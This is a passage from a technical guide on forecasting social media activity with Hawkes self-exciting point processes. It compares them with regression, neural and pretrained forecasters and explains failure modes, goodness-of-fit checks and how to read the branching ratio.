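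The data come from tweets between May and December 2014 that linked to YouTube videos. Rizoiu and colleagues kept 13,738 videos with at least 100 tweets and 100 shares in their first 120 days. They fitted the model to each video's first 90 days and forecast the total views over the next 30. The benchmark was a linear regression that predicts each future day's views from the 90 earlier daily counts and the share data, using the same coefficients for many videos.

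In this comparison, the error is the difference between a video's actual and predicted percentile by views. If a video's actual views put it at the 60th percentile of all videos and the forecast put it at the 55th, the error is 5 points. This keeps a few huge videos from dominating the average, but it also hides large errors on them. Views among the most popular 2.5% of videos vary by more than a factor of ten, so a forecast could be wrong by that factor and have an error of only 2.5 points.

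| Videos | Hawkes intensity process, mean (median) | Linear regression, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All 13,738 | 4.96 (3.0) | 6.94 (3.75) |
| The 4,006 with a large outside shock | 5.11 (3.25) | 9.24 (6.5) |

A shock is a jump in sharing during the forecast period far beyond anything in the first 90 days. The averages in the table imply errors of about 4.9 points for the Hawkes model and 6.0 for the regression on the remaining 9,732 videos. The Hawkes model was almost as accurate with a shock as without one, while the regression became much worse. This is probably because the Hawkes model has a rule for how each extra share turns into views over the following days, and the rule still applies when the number of shares is far outside its usual range.

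Both models used the actual number of shares for the 30 days of the forecast. This is reasonable for an advertiser who wants to know the effect of a planned campaign. It is less reasonable for other forecasters, because viewers create the shares by pressing a button under the video. More views bring more shares, so the future share counts contain information about the views being forecast. Rizoiu and colleagues tested whether past shares help to predict views, or past views help to predict shares, and found no consistent direction.

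The results show that a Hawkes model can predict views from known promotion better than a linear regression can. They don't show how well either model would perform if it also had to forecast the promotion. One example video had 36 shares and 15,687 views in its first 90 days, then 229 shares and 2.42 million views in the next 30. Without the later shares, the model could not have predicted the timing of this surge from the data.

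### News and conflict records

The 2021 study by Ng and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, used news reports and conflict records as outside signals, which viewers of a post don't create by viewing it. The study also tested the team's own long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that read a series step by step and keep a running summary of it.

They trained 12 networks for each platform. Three used only the platform's own daily numbers of shares and new users for each topic. The other nine each added one outside source: news coverage, a database of protests and armed conflicts, or Reddit activity. The three networks for each source looked back 14, 7 and 3 days and forecast 7, 3 and 1 days at a time, respectively.

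They combined the networks in three ways:

- platform data only, using whichever of the three networks did best in the week before the test
- a selected source, using whichever of the nine networks with outside data did best in that week
- an average of the forecasts from all nine networks with outside data

The table gives the RMSE in shares a day, averaged over topics and test weeks.

| Data | Hawkes | Platform data only | Selected source | Average of nine |
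|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | 26,912 | 24,206 | 26,332 | 22,472 |
| Venezuela, YouTube | 242 | 172 | 204 | 166 |
| China–Pakistan, Twitter | 3,085 | 2,560 | 3,066 | 2,950 |
| China–Pakistan, YouTube | 158 | 114 | 123 | 116 |

The fairest comparison is between the Hawkes model and the network with platform data only, because neither had any information from the test week. The network's RMSE was 10% to 29% lower in all four rows, but it had the advantage of training on all topics on the platform at once.

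The case for outside data is weaker than Ng and colleagues suggest. They report that designs with outside data beat the platform-only design in 91 of 120 cases, but they tested two such designs. If a win by either counts, three equally good designs would produce about 80 wins by chance. The selected source did worse than platform data alone in every row of the table. The average of nine forecasts did better on Venezuela and worse on the China–Pakistan corridor. Averaging forecasts usually reduces error whatever data they use, and the study doesn't compare against an average of platform-only networks.

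The outside data helped more with individual bursts. For the China–India border dispute on Twitter, the network using the selected outside source had an RMSE of 1,460 shares a day, compared with 2,820 using platform data alone and 5,328 for the Hawkes model. For tweets about international aid to Venezuela, news and conflict records helped the network follow the pattern of spikes, which the platform-only network missed, but the network with these records had a higher RMSE, at 109,674 against 100,245. For tweets about the former president Hugo Chávez, the network using the selected source forecast a large spike a few days off from when it occurred, so the nearly flat Hawkes forecast had a lower RMSE.

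The networks with outside data also had more recent information. Ng and colleagues assumed that the previous day's news, conflict and Reddit data were always available. By the last day of a week-long forecast, these networks had six days of such data from the test week, while the Hawkes model had no data from after the week began. The networks had no such advantage on the first day, but a real forecast made a week ahead could not use any data from the test week because it would not exist yet.

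The study by Ng and colleagues mixes two questions, whether a neural network is better than a Hawkes model and whether news helps. A Hawkes model with the previous day's news count in its background rate would have helped separate the two, but they didn't test one.

### Infections, shootings and terrorism

The August 2026 study *A Semiparametric Discrete Hawkes Model with a Collapsed Gaussian-Process Prior* compares the Hawkes model with its competitors using the same data and any available covariates for each. None of its five series comes from social media. They are weekly counts of dengue infections in Singapore and of cryptosporidiosis (a parasitic gut disease) infections in Germany, daily counts of shootings in New York City and in the whole United States, and daily counts of terrorist incidents worldwide.

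The study's model is a discrete Hawkes model with negative binomial counts. Its background rate follows annual and weekly cycles, and its kernel covers the previous 100 days or weeks. The kernel starts from a standard smooth curve, and a flexible correction fitted to the data can change its shape. In the national shooting data, for example, the fitted kernel has bumps at 7, 14 and 21 days.

The researchers fitted each model once, then forecast one day or week at a time through a test period of two to five years, using all counts up to the forecast date. They compared the forecasts by logarithmic score. The new model had the best score on four of the series, and on cryptosporidiosis it was level with another Hawkes model with a flexible kernel.

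The table gives the scores as ratios, which are easier to read. Each ratio is how many times more probability the new model gave to the actual count than one of three simpler models did, as a geometric average over the test period. The shooting models include temperature and public holidays.

| Series | Background rate only, no triggering | Hawkes with a constant background rate | Count regression (NB-INGARCH) |
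|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 10.6 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| Cryptosporidiosis | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| New York shootings | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| US shootings | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Terrorism | 3.30 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Self-excitation improves on a calendar regression in every series (first column), with gains from 11% for New York shootings to more than tenfold for dengue. Actual temperature and holidays raised the probability by only about 1.5% for New York and 10% for the whole country.

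The large ratios overstate what triggering would add in routine use. The background-only model stayed fixed for up to five years, while the Hawkes models could use recent counts to follow changes in the overall level of activity. In the terrorism data, activity was much higher in the test period than in most of the training period, so a fixed background rate was bound to forecast poorly. A regression refitted every week, or one with last month's average as a covariate, would have closed part of the gap. Comparisons between Hawkes and fixed-background models of posting volume call for the same caution.

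The other two columns show smaller differences. The count regression is closely related to the discrete Hawkes model (see the section on fitting). It did better than the Hawkes model with a constant background on cryptosporidiosis and US shootings, and worse on the other three series. For US shootings, a weekly cycle probably explains the difference, since the regression had one and the simple Hawkes model didn't. The choice of cycles and lags matters at least as much as the choice of model.

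Four neural networks (a simple feed-forward network, two recurrent networks and Amazon's recurrent forecasting model DeepAR) did significantly worse than the new Hawkes model on every series. On cryptosporidiosis, three of the four did worse than even the model without triggering. The training series were short for neural networks, from 314 weeks for dengue to 13,476 days for terrorism. A forecaster with a year of hourly post counts for one topic or account has a similarly short series of 8,760 values. Ng and colleagues had only 53 or 106 days, but they trained on 12 or 18 topics together.

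All these scores are for forecasts one step ahead, where self-excitation is most useful. On four of the five series, the kernel's positive weights add up to 0.9999, the highest total the researchers allowed. A model with a branching ratio this close to 1 can follow the level very well from day to day. But its forecasts for a month ahead would depend heavily on today's level, and the study didn't test them.

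### Neural point processes on retweets

Like a Hawkes process, a neural point process has an intensity that depends on past events, but it replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network. The network could in principle learn patterns that a sum of decaying effects can't represent, such as bursts that exhaust interest in a topic.

*EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) compares several such models on public data sets, including one of retweets. The task was to predict the next five events from the earlier ones. The table shows the symmetric percentage error in the predicted waiting times between events.

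| Model | Retweets | Stack Overflow | Amazon | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Hawkes process | 80.5 | 82.8 | 173.7 | 164.1 |
| CDiff, a neural model trained on each data set | 106.6 | 100.6 | 81.3 | 124.3 |
| Pretrained point-process model, fine-tuned | 83.0 | 86.4 | 78.7 | 146.9 |
| Short program written by a language model | 82.5 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 166.1 |

On retweets, the classical Hawkes process had the lowest error, though all four models were within 2% of each other on a second measure that also considers the type of each event. The Hawkes process also did best on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, but on the Amazon data it had more than twice the error of the other models. So a Hawkes process suits only some kinds of online activity, and retweets match its assumptions most closely.

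The last row comes from a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a small program and kept the versions that scored best. The final program predicts the next gap between events by combining the most recent gaps with an average gap. The search took about 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar, and the program did about as well as the Hawkes process on retweets. A complicated model apparently can't improve much on such a simple rule over five events.

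Results on predicting the time until the next post can't be applied to the number of posts tomorrow, because five retweets of a popular tweet can arrive within seconds. A model that is slightly wrong about each gap between posts can still be right about the daily total, while one that predicts each gap well can get the total wrong because small errors accumulate when it feeds its own predictions back in.

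### Pretrained time-series models on bursty data

A time-series model pretrained on a large collection of series can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. This would suit someone with only a few weeks of post counts. But the usual benchmark data, such as electricity demand, are much smoother than social media activity.

*NETBURST* (Guthula, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference on computer network traffic, which has long quiet stretches and sudden bursts. It compared its own model with forecasters including Chronos-2 (from Amazon), Toto (from the monitoring company Datadog) and the transformer Hawkes process, a neural point process. All the pretrained models except Toto were fine-tuned on the new data. The table gives the median percentage error for four of the paper's data sets.

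| Data | Variance divided by mean | Chronos-2 | Toto | Transformer Hawkes process | NETBURST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi demand | 4.7 | 51% | 136% | 59% | 58% |
| Electricity use | 35 | 7% | 34% | 357% | 11% |
| Campus network, by address | 1,200 | 98% | 134% | 3,864% | 57% |
| Research network, by address | 59 million | 74% | 163% | 95% | 59% |

The errors for network traffic cover only the intervals with a burst, so a model that always forecasts zero has an error of 100%. On the campus network, Chronos-2's error was barely lower. The transformer Hawkes process did far worse, because the error from an overestimate has no upper limit.

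NETBURST splits each series into the gaps between bursts and the sizes of the bursts, and predicts the two separately with a shared network. A marked Hawkes model similarly separates event times from marks. The comparison somewhat favours NETBURST, since Guthula and colleagues scored all models on the bursts it is built to predict. On the smooth data, Chronos-2 did as well as NETBURST or better.

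The ratios in the second column depend on the unit of traffic, so they can't be compared directly with the index of dispersion of post counts. The network data are in bytes, and converting them to kilobytes would divide the ratios by 1,000. Hourly counts for a busy topic also have few empty intervals, unlike one-second traffic to a single address, so the results are a better guide to quiet accounts and minor topics.

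In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested 12 pretrained models on five data sets of quiet series, in which many values are zero, including daily views of little-read Wikipedia pages. To assess how well each model predicted which of the next 64 days or hours would have any activity, they ranked these periods by the model's forecast and compared the ranking with that of a simple reference, usually the average pattern by season.

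On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, the best pretrained model beat the reference by at most 0.031 on any data set. For Wikipedia, the reference scored 0.015 and the best pretrained model scored 0.006 higher, so neither ranked the days much better than chance. On a second measure of ranking quality, the typical pretrained model did worse than the reference on all five data sets.

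Part of the problem is that seven of the 12 models give the median as their single-number forecast. The median is zero whenever the chance of any activity is below 50%, so an hour with a 1% chance gets the same forecast as an hour with a 49% chance. When Schoess and von Wangenheim averaged the predicted quantiles instead, most of these models ranked the periods better. Training a simple classifier on a model's internal features, with past activity as the target, improved the ranking in 29 of 30 cases.

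Adding up hourly medians can badly underestimate the daily volume of a quiet topic. Suppose a topic averages 0.6 posts an hour and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Each hour has a 55% chance of no posts, so its median is zero. The 24 medians add up to a forecast of zero posts for the day, but the expected number is 14.4. Anyone who uses a pretrained model for a quiet topic should add up the hourly means or forecast the daily total directly.

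## When the forecasts fail

A Hawkes forecast usually fails for one of a few reasons, and the pattern of its errors often shows which one. The cases below use the burst example from the forecasting section (μ = 4, n = 0.6 and a decay rate b of 1 per hour) unless they give other values.

### Outside events that no covariate foresaw

Suppose a power cut raises the background rate from 4 to 20 posts an hour, and the model has no covariate for it. After three hours the actual rate is 43 posts an hour. The model still assumes a background of 4, so it estimates the current rate at 27 and forecasts 98 posts for the next six hours. That forecast is right if the power comes back at that moment, because the model handles responses to earlier posts correctly, but if the power stays off, the expected number is 284.

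A failing forecast shows a run of errors in the same direction. Over the first three hours, people write about 48 more posts than the model predicts, even though it updates after every post.

One remedy is to let the data add the missing event. Rambaldi, Filimonov and Lillo (2016), in *Detection of intensity bursts using Hawkes processes*, did this for currency trading with

λ(t) = μ + αe^(−(t − z)/τ) + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

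where the middle term starts at an unknown time z. The shock brings ατ spontaneous events on average, and ατ/(1 − n) events in total. They fit the model with and without the shock and compare the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges each extra parameter the logarithm of the number of events. The shock has three parameters, so in a record of 1,000 posts it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 10.4 to stay in the model.

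Rambaldi and colleagues found that such shocks were frequent in exchange rates and that only a small fraction coincided with news. They also note that a scheduled event can bias the fit if it happens earlier or later than planned. Estimating z avoids this bias when a match kicks off late.

A fitted model can't predict when the next shock will come, but past shocks show how often to expect one. Suppose one day in 20 brings 200 extra spontaneous posts, which become 500 once the posts they trigger are included. Adding such shocks at random to the simulated paths raises the daily mean by only 25 posts but the standard deviation from 37 to about 115. Nearly all of the change is in the top 5% of paths, so the probabilities of a bettor's main ranges hardly change, while the chance of an extreme day becomes realistic.

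### Changes of level and of platform rules

Platforms can change the level of posting overnight, and unlike the effect of a shock, that change lasts. X changed its rules several times in 2026. By mid-June it had capped the daily activity of free, unverified accounts, according to Jo24's *قيود جديدة على منصة اكس تثير غضب المستخدمين وتحدد سقف التفاعل اليومي* (2026). In September it changed its payment terms after users abused them with unoriginal content, as Kwazi (2026) reported in *Musk's X changes the rules of paid content*. In October it began asking flagged accounts to pass a test to prove they are human, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026).

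It is unclear how much each change affected volume, but the changes would probably affect the model differently. Removing automated accounts mostly lowers the background rate if those accounts post on a schedule. A daily cap would lower the branching ratio on the busiest days, when it limits replies most.

A moderate change takes days to notice. In the running example, a 20% drop removes 48 posts a day, but the daily total has a standard deviation of about 38, so one low day is weak evidence of a change. Over a week the shortfall is 336 posts against a standard deviation of 102, which would rarely happen by chance. Counts for an unrelated topic help identify the cause. If both topics fall on the same day, the platform has probably changed, and if only the forecast topic falls, people have probably lost interest in it. In either case the analyst can re-estimate the level from the days since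 the change and keep the old kernel, as described in the section on data.

### Too few events to estimate triggering

A quiet topic may have too few posts to estimate how strongly each one triggers others. *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) tested this on simulated Hawkes processes and found very little bias in the estimated branching ratio beyond 200 to 400 events, unless the true ratio was close to 0 or 1. Near 0, the estimate is too high on average because it can't be negative, so a topic with no triggering tends to look slightly self-exciting.

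Estimates of the branching ratio can be imprecise even when their bias is small. With 3,500 events, which an account posting 350 times a week produces in ten weeks, errors of up to about 0.1 were still normal. If the estimate is 0.6, the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the long-window standard deviation could be anywhere from 2 to 3.3 times the Poisson figure.

With little data, the forecast can also depend heavily on the choice of kernel. Rizoiu and colleagues fitted two models to the first ten minutes of retweets of a *New York Times* article. With a power-law kernel, the branching ratio n was 0.92 and the forecast was 216 tweets in total, close to the actual 219. With an exponential kernel, n was 0.997 and the forecast was 1,603. Each future direct response adds 1/(1 − n) tweets to the forecast, or 12.5 in the first model and 333 in the second.

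The fitting program keeps n, the average number of posts that each post directly triggers, below 1, because at 1 the forecast total would be infinite. An estimate just below such a limit is a warning sign. So is an estimate of exactly zero, or one that changes a lot when the analyst adds a week of data or starts the search from different values.

The remedy is to use information from other sources. Suppose a quiet topic gives an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.2, and similar but busier topics average 0.6 and differ from each other by about 0.1. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives 0.66. *Learning Hawkes Processes from a Handful of Events* (Salehi, Trouleau and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to networks of many event streams. Its method learns from the data how strongly to constrain different parameters, and returns a distribution for each parameter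 instead of a single value. On short records it clearly beat the existing methods.

### A few very influential posts

In the same retweet example, the account that posted the article had 12,122 followers, but four of the accounts that retweeted it had between 99,000 and 193,000. When n is 0.6, a post that draws 60 direct responses leads to 150 posts in total, more than half of an ordinary day's volume in the running example.

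Such accounts also make the average branching ratio hard to estimate. Suppose follower counts follow a power law with exponent α, and influence is proportional to the count raised to the power β. The average influence, relative to an account with the smallest possible count, is then (α − 1)/(α − β − 1). With β = 1, it is 3 if α is 2.5 and 6 if α is 2.2, so a small error in α can double the estimated branching ratio. If β is α − 1 or more, the average is infinite. A few weeks of data may not contain any of the rare accounts that determine the average.

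When a single viral post causes the failure, the day's error nearly disappears if the analyst removes that post and its responses. Before such a post appears, the forecaster can only widen the upper end of the forecast, by drawing follower counts or numbers of responses from a long-tailed distribution. Once it has appeared, its first responses predict its eventual size better than its author's follower count does. *SEISMIC* uses these early responses to estimate a tweet's infectiousness.

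### An audience that runs out

The basic Hawkes process has no upper limit on the number of events, but a person normally retweets a post only once. Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues (2017), in *SIR-Hawkes*, multiply the whole intensity by

1 − Nₜ/N,

where Nₜ is the number of events so far and N is the size of the audience. With N = 1,000 and an initial branching ratio of 1.5, the effective ratio falls below 1 after 333 events, and the burst starts to die out even though the post is as attractive as before. The model is closely related to the standard epidemic model, in which an outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect.

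A forecast that ignores saturation is too high late in a burst, and the estimated branching ratio falls with each refit. Correcting for saturation early is difficult, because a small audience and a large one look the same until much of the audience has reacted. In simulations with a true audience size of 100, fitting by likelihood gave no valid estimate of the size in 56% of records after 5% of the events, and it needed about half of the events to estimate the size correctly.

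On three sets of real retweet data, the model with a limited audience typically predicted the remaining events better than the basic model once 80% of a cascade had been observed. Its accuracy varied widely when less than 40% had been observed. The paper suggests that a forecaster who needs an earlier prediction could estimate the audience size, N, from previous bursts on the same topic.

The correction suits a single post. In a discussion, people can post repeatedly and new people keep arriving, so a topic has no fixed N. Discussions die down because people lose interest, and a branching ratio that declines over time describes this better.

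### Bursts with a branching ratio above 1

During a scandal or a viral joke, each post may trigger more than one further post on average (n > 1) for a few hours, until people lose interest. Many fitting programs rule this out by requiring n < 1. Sornette (2026) argues in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that they shouldn't. A process with n above 1 has no stable mean, but it produces a finite number of events over any finite period. Its activity grows exponentially at the rate b(n − 1) until n falls below 1 again.

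The formula for the expected rate in the section on forecasting also works for n > 1 as long as the horizon is finite. With n = 0.6, the burst of 40 posts an hour falls to about 19 within three hours. With n = 1.35, the expected rate at that point is

−11.4 + 51.4e^(0.35 × 3) ≈ 136 posts an hour.

The expected number of posts over the three hours is 82 in the first case and 239 in the second.

A longer forecast depends most on when the episode ends. The table gives the expected number of posts over the next 24 hours if n stays at 1.35 for some time and then returns to 0.6.

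| Time until n returns to 0.6 | Expected posts in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Already back | 315 |
| 1 hour | 409 |
| 3 hours | 762 |
| 6 hours | 2,160 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the mean is 912 posts, which is higher than three of the four outcomes. A median and a range are more useful here than a mean.

Fitting a constant branching ratio n to a record that contains an episode with n above 1 gives a misleading estimate. Sornette simulated records lasting 40 times the average response delay. The branching ratio was 1.35 for a fifth of each record and 0.65 for the rest, so its average over time was 0.79. The constant-n model gave a median estimate of 0.96, because the fit weights events rather than time, and about 40% of the events occurred during the episode. In 86% of the records, a test couldn't rule out a ratio of 1 or more.

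The estimate of 0.96 is wrong for both states. If the average delay is one hour, excess activity halves every two hours in the calm state and doubles every two hours during the episode. In the fitted model, it halves every 17 hours.

### Dating an episode

Sornette's method starts from the expectation-maximisation procedure in the section on fitting, which gives each post a probability of being a response to each earlier one. It then lets n take three values, one before the episode, one during it and one after it:

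1. Choose a candidate start and end.
2. For each of the three periods, add up the probable responses to the posts written in that period, whenever the responses arrive.
3. Divide by the number of posts in the period. Posts near the end of the record count only partly, because some of their responses will arrive after it. The result is the new n for that period.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then compute the BIC.
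5. Try other start and end times, and keep the pair with the lowest BIC. If a constant n has a lower BIC still, conclude that there was no episode.

In a simulated record of 1,072 events with an episode from time 18 to 26, the search placed the episode at 17 to 26 and estimated a branching ratio of 1.28 within it. The simulated posts produced an average of 1.28 responses each, slightly below the 1.35 set in the model. Fitting a constant branching ratio to the record gave 0.95.

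Across 200 such records, the method found the end of the episode to within one average response delay in 87% of cases, but the start in only 54%. The start is harder to find because an episode begins with few events and ends at its peak, when there are many.

The chance of detecting an episode depends on how far n is above 1 and how many posts people write during the episode. By Sornette's formula, a 50% chance requires about 56 posts if n is 1.35, 560 if it is 1.10 and 2,100 if it is 1.05. A post counts in full only once its responses have had time to arrive, so at 40 posts an hour and an average delay of one hour, reaching that 50% chance takes a little over two hours if n is 1.35. Short or weak episodes will therefore go unnoticed in most topics.

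### Why the growth rate is easier to estimate than n

The growth rate is b(n − 1), so different pairs of b and n can produce the same growth. Activity grows at 0.35 per hour if n is 1.35 and responses take one hour on average, but also if n is 1.7 and they take two hours. Only the gaps between posts and their responses can distinguish these cases, and the gaps are hard to measure in a burst because each post has many possible parents.

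In the record described above, with the decay rate unknown, the fit gave b = 0.39 instead of 1 and n = 1.71 instead of 1.28. Both estimates were badly wrong, but the fitted growth rate was 0.280, compared with 0.279 in the simulation. Over 1,000 records, the typical error in the growth rate was about 0.05 whether or not the decay rate was known, but the typical error in n rose from 0.05 to 0.20 when it was unknown.

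This helps forecasters, because the forecast during an episode depends on b and n almost entirely through the growth rate. The growth rate also shows whether n is above 1, since it is positive only in that case. The separate values of b and n matter once the episode ends, because b then determines how fast the remaining responses arrive.

The growth rate should come from the fitted model rather than from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of recent counts. In one simulated record with a true growth rate of 0.10, lines fitted to three different stretches of the episode gave estimates of 0.41, 0.21 and 0.32.

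### Telling a burst from an outside surge

A rise in the background rate can produce the same hourly counts as a rise in n, but the timing of individual posts differs. Spontaneous posts arrive independently of earlier ones, while responses follow earlier posts after typical delays. Sornette fits four models, with no episode, an episode in n, an episode in the background rate, or both at once, and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. The two single-episode models have the same number of parameters, so BIC penalizes them equally.

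He tested this on 200 simulated records of each kind, with the decay rate known. When the background rate rose fivefold for eight delays and n stayed at 0.65, the method falsely detected a supercritical episode in 0.5% of records, compared with 2.5% without allowing for an outside surge. Allowing for a surge also reduced the share of real episodes detected from 78% to 71%.

The method is sensitive to the assumed response time. In a separate test that considered only episodes in n, assuming a response time twice the true one raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 34%. Estimating the decay rate from the data brought it back to 4%. No method can distinguish a change in n from a change in the background if the background changes as quickly as people respond. The simulated background is also constant apart from the surge, so with real posts μ(t) has to include the daily cycle, or the rise every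 morning may look like an episode.

Sornette tested the method on the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea. With n held constant, the estimate was 1.77 for the whole period. The three-period fit gave 27.5 for the first patient, 3.9 for people who fell ill between 17 and 27 May, and close to zero from 28 May on. Daily cases still rose until 1 June, because people infected earlier were still falling ill. With only the data available at the time, the method did not confirm the drop in n until 11 June. Posts will similarly keep rising for a while after people become less inclined to respond, and a forecaster will learn of the drop late.

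A few superspreaders could also explain the high middle value. The 27 people in that group infected about 104 others. If their true average were 1 or less, the probability of that many infections would be only 0.2%, even with extremely uneven transmission. The same calculation can test whether a burst of posts requires n > 1 or could come from just one or two popular authors.

### Checking the model with rescaled waiting times

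The standard check replaces the length of each gap between posts with the expected number of posts in that gap under the model. In the running example, posts at 12:00, 12:05 and 12:10 leave two five-minute gaps. The expected number is 0.43 for the first gap and 0.50 for the second, when activity was higher. If the model is right, these rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so 37% of them exceed 1 and 5% exceed 3. Too many short rescaled gaps in one stretch suggest an outside event, and too many long ones every night suggest that the model is missing a daily cycle.

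Analysts usually compare the gaps with the exponential distribution using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. The test is too lenient when they fit and test the model on the same data, because the parameters have adapted to the chance features of the record. Baars, Can and Laeven (2025), in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, simulated 500 records from a correct model. A 5% test should reject about 25 of them, but a test that ignored the estimation error rejected at most one. Tests on rescaled gaps had the same weakness.

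Their corrected test changes some conclusions. For a well-known model of 483 earthquakes, the usual test gives a p-value of 0.64, which looks like an excellent fit. The corrected test gives 0.11 or 0.06, depending on the statistic.

Testing on fresh data causes the opposite problem. *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (2024) found that the test rejects correct models too often, because errors in the estimated parameters look like errors in the model. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) describes a remedy for analysts with many separate records. They rescale each record, join a random subset end to end and test the result.

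A forecaster with one topic has only one record, and the test by Baars and colleagues doesn't cover background rates that vary over time. The practical choice is therefore to simulate a few hundred records from the fitted model, refit the model to each and compute the same statistic. If the real record's value is more extreme than 95% of the simulated values, the model doesn't fit. This method also works for hourly counts. *Robust Estimation of Self-Exciting Generalized Linear Models with Application to Neuronal Modeling* (2015) notes that binning can change the distribution of the rescaled gaps, and uses a long simulation instead of the exponential distribution as its reference.

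### What a pass does not prove

The test on gaps can miss gross errors. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues, 2021) points out that deleting every event in the second half of a record leaves one unusually long gap, which barely changes the result. Data from a collection script that crashed halfway through could therefore pass. The paper proposes adding up the squares of the rescaled gaps and dividing by the total rescaled time, which gives about 2 for a correct model. If the total rescaled time is 1,000 and the second half of the events is missing, the value is about 251.

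Passing a goodness-of-fit test also gives little information about the kernel's tail, which determines how much of a burst is still to come the next day. Baars and colleagues simulated some records from a power-law kernel that closely resembled an exponential one. Even their corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the exponential model for only 7% of these records, and for 6% when the records were ten times longer. Passing also doesn't prove that posts trigger one another or that next week will resemble the record.

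A forecaster can check more directly by counting how often past forecast intervals contained the actual total. Of 40 daily 95% intervals, about 38 should contain it, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a count of 33 would be clear evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Misses that are all above the interval suggest shocks or supercritical episodes, and a cluster of misses on one side after a certain date suggests that the level of posting has changed.

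Good average coverage can hide bad forecasts. If the intervals contain every total on quiet days but only half of the totals on the 10% of days with a burst, average coverage is still 95%. The analyst should therefore compute coverage separately for forecasts that start in quiet and in busy periods. Very wide intervals also have good coverage, so the analyst still needs the CRPS or the logarithmic score.

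### Adjusting the forecast

Refitting the whole model on a few days of data gives noisy estimates, so a refit on so little data should normally update only the level. During a burst, the analyst can also re-estimate n from the last few hours if there are enough posts.

Sornette's results favour a branching ratio n that changes suddenly a few times over one that varies smoothly. When he smoothed both the background rate and n over time, one setting detected 94% of the real episodes of n above 1, but it also falsely detected an episode in 34% of the records that contained only an outside surge. The simulated paths in the forecast should draw an episode's remaining length from past episodes, because holding n fixed above 1 soon produces absurdly large totals.

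A random factor applied to the whole day adds more spread to a daily total than a negative binomial distribution with a separate factor for each hour, because the hourly factors average out. If the daily factor has a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of a 240-post day rises from 37 to about 61. The analyst can draw the daily factor from past ratios of actual to forecast totals, which also gives the forecast heavier tails by including occasional extreme days.

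Averaging the Hawkes forecast with persistence limits the error when volume shifts to a new level, because persistence adapts without anyone having to detect the change. In the running example, the typical error for a daily total several days ahead is 38 posts for a correct Hawkes model, 54 for persistence and 42 for their average. If volume falls by 100 posts a day and the Hawkes model still uses the old level, its error rises to 107. Once persistence has caught up, its error is still 54, and the average has an error of 66.

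## What the fitted parameters do and do not show

Many analysts fit a Hawkes model less for its forecasts than for its parameters, which seem to explain why people post. The branching ratio n equals the share of posts triggered by earlier posts, so an estimate of 0.6 suggests that other users' posts prompted 60% of the activity and outside causes prompted the rest. The covariate weights seem to show how much each outside cause matters.

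Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, take their earlier estimates of n, 0.7 to 0.8, to mean that past trades caused 70% to 80% of recent trades in US stock-index futures and major commodity futures. But they note that this share equals n exactly only when the background rate is constant, and most of their paper is about how estimates of n go wrong.

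### A hashtag split in two

Twitter labels retweets, which makes it possible to check this reading. Fujita, Medvedev and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media*, collected 13.4 million tweets with the hashtag #bitcoin from January to late August 2017. They estimated the outside and self-excited parts of the activity from the tweet times alone, then compared the result with the labels. Their model of the posting rate is

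λ(t) = exp(γ(t) + α Σ h(t − tᵢ)).

Here γ(t) is the outside influence, α is the strength of self-excitation, and h is an exponential kernel with an average delay set to 60 seconds. Because the tweet rate is an exponential function of these terms, the effects of past tweets multiply instead of adding up. The method assumes that γ(t) changes slowly and estimates from the data how slowly.

In three separate weeks, the estimated outside activity stayed close to the rate of original tweets. The method attributed the large peaks to self-excitation, and according to the labels, these peaks consisted of retweets. In *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors*, Koyama and Shinomoto (2020) found a similar match with an ordinary additive Hawkes model. Their estimate of outside activity in an online debate was close to the number of first comments, and the remaining activity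 was close to the number of follow-up comments.

Post times can therefore contain information about who responds to whom. But the bitcoin data suited the method, since original tweets arrived at a steady rate while retweets came in bursts. If an exchange had collapsed and thousands of people had each written their own tweet about it, the method would have attributed much of the surge to self-excitation, because it allows outside influences to change only slowly. Fujita and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

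The labels are also an imperfect measure of influence. If someone hears about a price jump on television and retweets the first post they find, the retweet counts as triggered even though they are responding to the television. An original tweet may respond to something its author read on Twitter an hour earlier. Fujita and colleagues themselves call the division into outside and internal causes "a controversial philosophical problem".

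### A hidden signal that looks like triggering

The most serious objection to reading n as influence is that the fitted n can be high even when nobody is responding to anybody. Omitting an outside signal from the model, such as public interest in a topic that rises and falls over several hours, is enough to cause this.

Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, give a formula for the size of the error. If the true branching ratio is n, the apparent one is

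apparent n = 1 − (1 − n)/√F, where

F = 1 + 2 × signal variance × persistence time / mean rate.

The signal variance is the variance that the hidden signal adds to the background rate. The persistence time is the time it takes for the signal's correlation with its present level to fall to 37%.

The formula follows from the long-window variance. A hidden signal multiplies the ratio of variance to mean by F, giving F/(1 − n)². A Hawkes model without the signal must produce the same ratio from triggering alone, so its branching ratio satisfies 1/(1 − apparent n)² = F/(1 − n)².

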